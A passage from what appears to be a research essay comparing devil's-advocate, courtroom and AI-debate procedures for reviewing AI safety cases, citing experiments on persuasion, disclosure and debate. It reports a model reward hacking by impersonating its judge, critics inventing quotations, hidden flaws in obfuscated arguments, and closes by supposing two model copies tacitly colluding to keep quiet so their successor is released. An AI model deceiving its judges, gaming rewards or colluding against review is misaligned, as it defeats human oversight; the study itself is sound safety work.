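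*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a dissenter who believed what she said with three versions of a devil's advocate assigned to object. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions to the problem under discussion than any of the devil's advocates did. This is plausibly because listeners feel less need to reconsider their views when they know that someone has been told to disagree.

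The two findings are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still be worse than a sincere one. Neither is much evidence about a review in which the advocate is far more skilled than the objector, because the studies measured the quality of decisions and ideas, not the chance that a judge accepts a sound objection after hearing an excellent reply.

The experiments also differ from the Vatican's practice. The promoter was a career official who had months or years with the evidence and could influence how the Church collected it. A member of the training team writes OpenAI's dissent report. If the company picks that person without regard to their views, the report may be closer to the role-play in the experiments. Choosing someone who already has doubts about the system would bring it closer to sincere dissent, but only if employees with doubts felt able to admit them.

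### Would the office work with a weaker objector?

Three features of the old procedure do not require the objector to match the advocate's skill. The first is the standing duty to object, which Israel's military-intelligence review unit also has. An employee who must write objections to every case needs less courage than one who volunteers them, and colleagues have less reason to take offence. The drawback is that even sound cases receive objections, so the judge learns nothing from an objection's existence and has to examine its content.

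Written exchange gives the judge time to do that, and short documents would keep an AI advocate from using the long, instant replies that AI persuaders used against the debaters. Successive rounds add further protection, because the promoter could respond when the advocate's answer raised a new problem or avoided the old one. If a review allows only one dissent report and one reply, the dissenter cannot respond to the advocate's answer.

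Refusal as the default helps when the judge is uncertain. If the objector raises a real flaw and the advocate cannot answer it, the case fails even if the objector argues badly. However, somebody still has to decide whether an answer is satisfactory, and a very persuasive advocate may make almost any answer seem so. The default would protect the decision better if the judge required particular kinds of answer, such as a new test run by someone else, rather than a better explanation of the old results. Refusal is also more expensive for an AI company than for the Church. A candidate for sainthood can wait a century, but a company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, so its managers will be under pressure to accept weak answers.

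These features mainly protect the recognition rate and do much less for the detection rate, because a duty to object does not help a person see a flaw that is beyond their understanding. The promoter's control over witnesses and questions did help with detection, and an objector who can order new tests of an AI system would have a similar advantage. But if an AI advocate can hide a flaw in an argument that no human reviewer can follow, the objector will fulfill the duty by raising lesser points, which the advocate will answer.

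The earlier formula gives a rough idea of when the procedure becomes a formality, though there is no sharp threshold. If the judge begins with a 0.5 chance that the system is safe and the recognition rate is 0.9, the objector must find about 37% of fatal flaws for a completed review to raise that chance even to 0.6. If the objector finds only 10%, it rises to 0.52. The file would look much the same in both cases, with objections, replies and a signed decision. A company would therefore have to measure the detection rate separately, for instance by planting known flaws in practice cases and counting how many the objector finds.

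## Opposing lawyers before a neutral court

Courts in the English-speaking world mostly leave the task of objecting to whoever stands to lose, whereas the Vatican gave it to a permanent official. In this adversarial procedure, each side has a lawyer who argues only for that side, and a judge or jury that has done no investigating of its own decides between them. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor is in much the same position as someone writing a safety case, since both ask for a decision and must justify it. The defence lawyer is the objector. Researchers have measured what happens when the defence lawyer is better or worse and the rest of the procedure stays the same, but nobody has done this for objectors in safety reviews.

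American law recognises that a trial depends on the lawyer who challenges the prosecution. *Slipping Away from Justice* (Shinall, 2010) quotes a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that a trial becomes "presumptively unreliable" if the defence lawyer entirely fails to test the prosecution's case. A defendant whose lawyer tested it badly finds it much harder to overturn the verdict.

### Six rules that restrain an advocate

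The burden of proof determines who loses when the judge is unsure. An American prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff in most civil cases only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The burden applies even if nobody opposes the advocate. But like the Vatican's default of refusal, it does not stop a persuasive advocate from talking the judge out of a justified doubt.

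The judge may also take the lack of a good objection as proof that an AI system is safe. Suppose the judge starts with a 0.5 chance that the system is safe and will approve it only at 0.95. By the earlier formula, a review that ends without a successful objection justifies approval only if the detection rate times the recognition rate is at least about 0.95. If the two rates are equal, each must be at least about 0.97.

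Disclosure rules make each side hand over evidence it would rather withhold. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, American prosecutors have had to give the defence any important evidence that favours the defendant. Parties to civil suits can also demand each other's documents. These rules reduce the advantage of the side that holds more evidence. The side that receives the documents needs time and technical knowledge to go through them, but it doesn't need to be eloquent. Enforcement is the weak point, because a side can't easily complain about a document it doesn't know exists. An advocate can also hand over so many documents that the important ones are hard to find.

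Cross-examination depends heavily on the lawyer's skill. In one bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal Swiss account. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his reply was literally true and the lawyer should have noticed that it did not answer the question.

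An AI system that gives quick, fluent answers would probably be hard to catch out in this way. But reviewers could ask many fresh copies of it the same question in different words and compare the answers, which they cannot do with a human witness. This would expose inconsistencies, but not a falsehood that every copy repeats.

As Bronston's case shows, penalties for false statements do not deter people from misleading others with true ones. The penalties work best on specific claims that someone can check later, such as the number of tests a company ran. They don't require a skilled opponent at the hearing, but somebody must eventually discover the lie and show that the speaker knew the statement was false. Nobody can imprison an AI system, so a reviewing body would have to make a person at the company sign a statement that the facts in its safety case are true.

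Courts also limit what experts may tell a jury. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge must first consider whether the expert's method is reliable. The judge may ask, for example, whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other specialists accept it. A charming expert with a bad method should therefore never reach the jury. The opposing lawyer usually raises the challenge and has to know enough to see that the method is doubtful. Federal judges can appoint their own experts but rarely do.

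Equal limits on pages and speaking time require no skill from the opponent. The US Supreme Court normally hears each side for half an hour. Such limits would take away an AI advocate's advantage in volume, but holding an AI to human length and speed only brought it down to the level of coached, world-class debaters. Equal limits can also hurt the objector, because a statistical claim made in one sentence may take a page to refute. A review might therefore give the objector more space than the advocate.

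### What a judge can learn from silence

Disclosure would matter less if an advocate gained nothing by hiding evidence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when a judge can learn the truth from people who want a particular answer. In its model, advocates can leave facts out but cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever they say. If the judge knows which facts matter and what the advocate wants, they may not need a second advocate.

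Suppose a developer has tested a model's safeguards against 100 attacks. The safeguards stopped 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 of them, and the judge considers these five results equally likely. The developer can publish the true result or say nothing.

If developers always kept quiet, the judge would guess the average, 80. A developer with a result of 90 or 100 would then do better to publish it. The judge knows this, so would take silence to mean 60, 70 or 80, and guess 70. A developer with 80 would therefore publish too. That leaves 60 and 70, with an average of 65, so a developer with 70 would also publish. Only a developer with 60 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the judge can read silence as the worst result.

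Eloquence makes no difference here, because the judge draws the conclusion from the number's absence. But the judge has to know that the number exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that this reasoning breaks down when judges are unsure what the advocate knows.

In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and that untested safeguards would stop 80 attacks on average. Honest developers with no result also say nothing, so the judge cannot tell them apart from developers withholding bad results. Developers whose safeguards stopped 60 or 70 attacks stay silent, those whose safeguards stopped 80 or more publish, and the judge's best guess after silence is about 76. For a developer whose safeguards stopped 60 attacks, staying silent therefore raises the judge's estimate by about 16.

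A reviewer who sees twelve good results and doesn't know that the developer ran twenty evaluations is in a similar position. If developers had to register every test before running it, the reviewer could treat each missing result as a bad one. Somebody would have to check that developers did not run unregistered tests, but an inspector with access to the company's computers could do this without being good at arguing.

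An opposing advocate can help a judge who knows less. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the judge's need to know the subject and to see through the parties' strategies, because each side wants to reveal what the other leaves out. But a side can reveal only what it knows and can prove, so an objector who sees only the finished safety case cannot supply the eight missing evaluations.

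The model has two further limits. First, some of the most important claims about an AI system are hard to verify. A judge can check that safeguards stopped 97 attacks in a test, but there may be no reliable way to check that the system has no concealed aims. Second, the judge in the model understands what each fact means once somebody has revealed it, so the recognition rate is in effect 1. Milgrom and Roberts's result therefore does not cover an advocate who hides nothing but persuades the judge that the damaging facts don't matter.

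### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

In these examples the parties already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, use incentives to explain why a decision-maker might have two partisans collect it. A simplified example shows how their argument works.

Suppose a company cannot tell how hard an investigator has looked, so it pays by result. The company will delay a new model by default, and it pays the investigator $10,000 if the findings change that decision. The investigator soon finds good evidence for approval. Another week's work would take $1,000 worth of effort and has a 30% chance of turning up equally good evidence against approval. The two findings would cancel out, the company would delay the model, and the investigator would lose the bonus. The investigator therefore does better to stop looking, or to withhold any evidence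 against approval. Paying the investigator when the default stands would be no better, because the easiest way to earn the money would then be to find nothing.

Now suppose the company offers a second person $10,000 for preventing approval. A 30% chance of $10,000 is worth $3,000, so the extra week is worthwhile. With one person looking for reasons to approve and another for reasons to refuse, the company hears more of the evidence on both sides.

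This reasoning requires evidence that the judge can verify, and it is strongest when the company can reward people only for the decision, not for the evidence itself. A later economics paper, *Partisan Advocates*, lets the contract depend on the information provided and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Partisans also have more reason to hide evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more the two disagree, the more reason the adviser has to search for evidence, but the less of that evidence the adviser reveals. The stronger motive to search is a reason to give the dissent report to someone with real doubts about the system, as the experiments on sincere dissenters also suggested. Because the dissenter also has more reason to hide evidence,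 they should have to file everything they find, including anything that favours approval.

*Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) showed that a decision-maker can sometimes decide more accurately by relying on a biased expert than by investigating directly, even if the expert is no better at research.

These models suggest that rivalry raises the detection rate, but only while the objector has a fair chance of finding a flaw. If an AI advocate has hidden the flaw so well that the extra week has a 1% chance of exposing it, the objector's expected reward drops from $3,000 to $100. The objector then has no more reason to search than the neutral investigator did. A bonus of more than $100,000 would restore the incentive, but the objector would still miss the flaw 99 times out of 100.

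### How much a better lawyer changes

People choose their lawyers, and good lawyers can choose their cases, so simply comparing lawyers' results is misleading. Philadelphia came close to running an experiment. From April 1993, the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race and criminal record.

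Many defendants later changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, only 59% of those assigned to public defenders still had one, while about 16% of the others had acquired one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as first assigned and scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, 26.2% of defendants assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 points. The share who actually had a public defender differed by about 44 points between the groups, so having one reduced the chance of a life sentence by an estimated 6.7 divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. The estimates below also adjust for the charges and the defendants' backgrounds.

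| Outcome | Defendants assigned to appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (could easily be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

In relative terms, public defenders cut murder convictions by 19% and life sentences by 62%. The life-sentence figure is much more reliable. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions is only 5.1 percentage points, which could be chance, and even the adjusted figure is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anderson had previously worked in a different unit of the public defenders' organisation, but the random assignment leaves little room for his sympathies to affect the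 result.

The public defenders probably got better results because they prepared better. They were salaried, worked in pairs, and had investigators and a budget for experts. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. In comparable federal cases, in which prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which avoided a murder conviction. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial and gained little from it.

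The study cannot show which defendants were guilty of murder, so it cannot show that the public defenders brought verdicts closer to the truth. But the two groups had much the same mix of cases, so a system that responded only to the facts would have produced similar outcomes for both. Anderson and Heaton describe the lawyer's effect as "noise". The effect was large even though prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and disclose evidence favourable to the defence, so these protections did not make up for an underpaid defence lawyer.

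Differences between individual lawyers matter too. In the public defender's office that serves Las Vegas, supervisors assigned lawyers to hearing dates before anyone knew which defendants would appear. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, used this to compare 76 lawyers across 11,866 felony cases. On average, 39% of clients were locked up, but clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than clients of one at the 10th. Some of this gap is probably luck. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of around ten points between the 90th and 10th percentiles even if all the lawyers were equally good. Abrams and Yoon could still confidently reject that all the lawyers were equally able.

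*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller gap in a large Texas county. The study covered minor charges, which the county assigned to 180 private lawyers through a rotating list. Defendants were 6 percentage points more likely to have their charges dismissed with a lawyer at the 90th percentile than with one at the 10th. The average chance of dismissal was 53%.

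The traits of the better lawyers differed between the two studies. In Las Vegas, a lawyer with ten extra years in the office obtained sentences about 17% shorter, and the ranking of the lawyer's law school made no clear difference. In Texas, the better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. Seniority and qualifications may therefore be almost no help to a company choosing an objector. Measuring how many planted flaws each candidate finds would be a better guide.

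Far fewer than 5% of the Las Vegas cases went to trial, so these results mainly reflect negotiation and preparation. Shinall studied 320 jury trials in four American cities, in which judges, jurors and opposing lawyers rated each lawyer's skill from 1 to 7. The defence lawyer's rating had no significant effect on the chance of conviction, whoever gave it. Each extra point that jurors gave the prosecutor was associated with a rise of about 22 percentage points in the chance of conviction, but judges' ratings of the same prosecutors had no detectable effect.

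Shinall concludes that a skilled prosecutor can sway a jury, but jurors who found the evidence convincing may instead have given the prosecutor credit for it. Nobody assigned these lawyers at random, and 320 trials are too few to rule out a moderate effect of defence skill. The study is therefore weak evidence that courtroom skill matters less than preparation, and it does little to undermine the findings from Philadelphia and Las Vegas.

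The importance of what happens before trial is worrying for safety reviews. Rules about cross-examination and speaking time apply only at a hearing, so if the training team and the dissenter settle most of their differences beforehand, an AI advocate can do much of its persuading outside those rules. A written record of every objection, including those the dissenter later dropped, would let the judge see what had been negotiated away.

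### Would it be better to let the judge investigate?

In the inquisitorial procedure used in much of continental Europe, a judge or other official leads the inquiry, decides which witnesses to call and asks most of the questions. This gives a skilful advocate less control, but it depends on one person staying open-minded while building up a picture of the case.

In one experiment described in *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker led participants to expect that a defendant was guilty, then presented the evidence through either one neutral person or two opposing advocates. The participants' initial expectation affected their verdicts less when they heard the two advocates. Hearing opposing advocates may therefore help a judge who comes to a safety review already confident in the company.

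In another experiment, law students could buy facts about a case, and those representing a client whose case looked weak bought more than neutral investigators did. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument. But because the weaker side searched harder, the evidence that reached the judge looked more evenly balanced than the facts were. In a safety review, this effect might help someone objecting to a sound system or defending a dangerous one.

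In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that adversarial procedure suits disputes about how to divide things fairly, but that a disinterested decision-maker should control the inquiry when the aim is to find the truth. Whether an AI system could help someone cause a catastrophe is mainly a question of fact, so by their reasoning a judge-led review would be better.

Block, Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures more directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). They gave one party a hidden fact that damaged its case and measured how often it came out. When only that party knew anything about the fact, questioning by the judge revealed it more often than questioning by the parties. When the opponent had a clue, questioning by the parties worked better. An opponent who knows roughly what to ask about can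 pursue it harder than a judge who does not.

An objector who sees only the finished safety case is close to the condition in which the judge did better, while one who has worked on the model, or can search its test records, is closer to the condition in which the opponent did better. A company could combine the two procedures by having the judge order tests and question the developer first, then give the results to an objector who argues against approval.

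These experiments used students and short, artificial disputes, and did not make one side far better at arguing than the other, so they cannot show whether an investigating judge would resist a superhuman advocate. Such a judge would at least choose the questions, but would still have to evaluate the answers, perhaps without an opponent to point out their flaws.

### Which rules would survive a much better advocate

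A complete register of tests would carry over best to the review of AI safety cases, provided that reviewers treat every missing result as a bad one. An advocate cannot supply a missing result by argument, and a clerk could apply the rule. Personal penalties for false factual statements should also keep much of their effect, at least where an inspector can check the facts. Page and time limits would help, but they leave the advocate free to choose the most persuasive words that fit.

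The verdict in a cross-examination or a contest between rival experts would mostly reflect the difference in skill between the two sides. In both, the judge relies largely on the objector to show what is wrong with the evidence, and the advocate gets a chance to explain it away. Screening experts' methods in advance would work better if the reviewing body published its standards before the developer submitted anything and employed its own specialists to apply them. If it waited for the objector to challenge each method, a weak objector would let bad ones through.

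The burden of proof would best withstand persuasive advocacy if the rules defined proof in advance, for example as a minimum score on a test that outsiders had designed and run. An advocate could not then change the result just by persuading the judge, but might still influence the people who set the minimum.

None of these rules would expose a flaw that the objector cannot understand. The evidence from Philadelphia suggests that money, staff and access can make a human objector much more effective, and a company could provide all three now. If those were not enough, the objector would probably need an AI system of comparable ability, which is the idea behind debate between AI systems.

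## Risk cases and debate experiments with AI advocates

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for regulators to strengthen human objectors. Whoever evaluates a developer's safety case would also read a risk case, in which a third party argues that the same system is dangerous. They describe this as putting the AI system "on trial", though the system, unlike a human defendant, would get no presumption of innocence.

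### Who would write and fund a risk case

A red team or another group of outside experts would write the risk case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund competent red-teaming organisations and give other experts reasons to contribute, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Ideally, the two sides would answer each other several times, partly in person, before the evaluators decided. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military aircraft, earlier proposed turning safety cases into risk cases, but Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to read both.

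A risk case can cover more than a dissent report because its writers don't have to follow the developer's argument. If a safety case rests on a model's low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities, a dissenter would probably question the scores. Someone writing a risk case could instead argue, without disputing the scores, that criminals might steal the model and train it further, a hazard the developer may not have listed. This partly answers Leveson's complaint about reviewers who adopt the safety case's list of hazards.

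A risk case is also easier to make than a safety case in one respect. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a single demonstration can show that a system has a dangerous ability, while showing that it lacks one requires arguing that nobody could have elicited it. Even a very persuasive advocate would struggle to explain away a working demonstration. Risk cases should therefore work best for exposing dangerous abilities and worst for exposing concealed aims, which a system might not reveal until after its release.

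Funding alone would not give these experts access to the model or the ability to see a flaw that an AI advocate has hidden. Debate between AI systems is meant to help expose hidden flaws by making the objector as skilled as the advocate.

### How AI debate is meant to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), all then at OpenAI, set out rules for debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins. The paper proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A model would debate copies of itself and be rewarded for winning, and it could later answer questions without a debate. A safety review could use the same procedure to test a particular argument.

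In the paper's example, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If both systems always choose their strongest reply, the person judging the debate only has to evaluate the point at which one of them runs out of answers, rather than compare every feature of the two places.

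Another of the paper's examples shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million and says how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob names a false count again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to do some addition and check whether that one number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers. If Alice's total is right, Bob never has a false count to name.

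Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle questions in NP, which is probably a much smaller class. They present the theorem as an analogy, since real judges are people and real debaters are not perfect.

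With human judges, debate rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether the premise holds in a given setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published later that year, asked whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

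Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. In the paper's only experiment, two AI systems argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six of its pixels to a simple image classifier acting as judge. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A debater could pick a misleading pixel but could not change its colour. In a safety review, the developer's test records would take the place of the image, so debate would not remove the developer's advantage in evidence.

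### What happened when people judged

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people who begin with mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They recruited 507 people online, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

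Each judge chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, called consultancy, judges instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, whether true or false. Guessing would have been right half the time.

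| Procedure | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for single judges in debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. Judges in the debate condition started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Based on the percentages, only about 92 people judged debates alone and about 80 took part in consultancy. With groups that small, a final gap of nine points could easily be luck. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate, which is a bad sign for any review in which the judge questions the advocate and hears from nobody else.

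Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked whether rhetoric could win a debate regardless of the truth. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story with a known solution. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had one debater use a manipulative style: unnecessary length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an appeal to people's tendency to cling to the first facts they hear. The truthful side used these styles as often as the false side.

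On average, manipulation moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the manipulation from one debater to the other therefore changed the chance of choosing a given suspect by about 17 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues had first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulating side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of typical jargon or padding. But an AI advocate rewarded for winning would also search for the most effective rhetoric, and could try far more versions than the researchers did.

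Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulating side, and those judges chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who wrote about matters such as motive were right 46% of the time. Perhaps more careful people simply pay more attention to physical evidence, but requiring safety reviewers to cite a test result for every conclusion would be easy.

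Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the two stories in which the truthful side opened may have been easier. There were only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of a given story. A review could avoid any effect of speaking order by having both sides submit their opening arguments at the same time.

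### Should a panel discuss the case before voting?

Groups did best in Carro and colleagues' human experiments, but discussion did not help them. Judges who held discussions were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it. The voting figures come from recombining individual answers, not from a separate experiment, so they need to be replicated. Even without a group, judges who were more confident were more often right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of judges were right after reading the debate, compared with 75% of the quarter or so who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

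Discussion among AI judges can go wrong. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief and others a false one, and had them discuss the debate in panels of three. A judge who was alone in the minority changed its answer 25.8% of the time if it had begun with the true belief, compared with 17.7% if it had begun with the false one. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

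Discussion instead raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason for the gain. Larger panels were not reliably better than smaller ones.

This suggests that the senior leaders who can veto a training run at OpenAI should each record their verdict and confidence before they meet. Otherwise someone who has recognised a real flaw may give way to colleagues who have not. Choosing people with different backgrounds, including some from outside the company, would probably help more than adding another executive.

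### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

A company that wants to check thousands of arguments cannot have a person read every one, so researchers also test AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

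Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an AI critic is useful. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles so they could check every answer automatically. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

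The critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the error that matters most in a safety review.

Elasky and colleagues found that, for a pairing to succeed, the critic had to classify answers better than the judge could alone, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts examined. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked in 67–82% of cases when it heard only the proposer, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part. It tended to summarise the disagreement as though reporting testimony. Neither condition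 was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later replies, verdicts in the successful pairings stayed the same 94–99% of the time. A company could therefore start with a much simpler process than debate, in which an independent critic reviews each argument and the judge has time to check the critique.

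Replies seem to matter more when training rewards the debaters for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

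Training the same model to also act as a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster. A critique slowed the decline, and adding the solver's reply slowed it further. With both, the model was almost as accurate as when it had trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

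The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The solver's reply may have helped mainly by exposing these false claims. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win, which could explain why later replies added nothing in their experiment.

Without word limits, the critic dominated the game because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Debate training therefore needs protection against dishonest objectors as well as dishonest advocates. In the earlier formula, an objector who bluffs successfully raises *f*, the chance that the judge rejects a safe system because of a false objection.

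### A flaw that both sides know exists and neither can find

Bob could win the prime-counting debate because he could tell which of Alice's counts was false. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when the honest debater cannot tell which claim is false.

1. Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. It is actually the product of two enormous primes, so exactly one number between 2 and its square root divides it.
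2. Bob runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal what divides it. The judge doesn't understand the test and can only check individual divisions.
3. Alice sorts the possible divisors into 100 ranges and makes 100 smaller claims, each saying that one range contains no divisor. Ninety-nine of them are true.
4. The rules require Bob to name the false claim. Nobody knows a practical way to find the divisor, so he has to guess, and if each range is equally likely to contain it, he guesses wrong 99 times out of 100.
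5. Alice keeps splitting the range Bob chose until the judge can check a single division. It comes out in her favour, and she wins with a false answer.

Bob is as capable as Alice here, and he knows she is wrong. Questioning her more closely wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the divisor is either. The judge also can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, since he could say the same about a sound argument.

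An AI-written safety case could have the same structure, with thousands of plausible steps, one of which is false. The objector might have strong general evidence against the conclusion, such as dangerous behaviour by a similar system, but be unable to say which step is false. Giving the objector equal skill therefore doesn't always remove the advantage that a hidden flaw gives the advocate.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false step. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

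In simplified form, Alice's challenge works like a bet at Bob's odds. In the example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If Alice says one of these figures is too low, she gains 1 point if the range contains no divisor and loses 99 points if it does. Without knowing where the divisor is, she breaks even on average. Bob's figures also imply that one of the 100 claims is false, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime, and Bob defeats the false argument without finding its flaw.

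The method needs a condition called stability, which means that an argument's conclusion hardly changes when the estimates for its steps change slightly. Suppose the number is prime, so that all 100 claims are true, but Bob puts each at 99%. Each estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them. But if the claims were independent, his figures would give only a 37% chance that all of them were true, and an honest Alice could lose. She would need a stable argument, such as one of the short proofs that mathematicians can construct for prime numbers.

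Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest side has a stable argument. Bob also needs computing power comparable to Alice's, the judge has to be right about the smallest claims, and training has to bring both debaters close to their best play. It is unclear how many true claims about AI safety have stable arguments. A safety case that depends on a hundred things all going right would not have a stable argument, while a case with several independent safeguards might. Reviewers could reasonably prefer the second kind of case even if they never hold a debate.

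### Would an AI objector want to object?

These protocols assume that the objector tries to win, but it might not if it shares the advocate's interests. For example, two copies of a model might both prefer that the company release their successor without further changes. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out that the other had the same reason to keep quiet.

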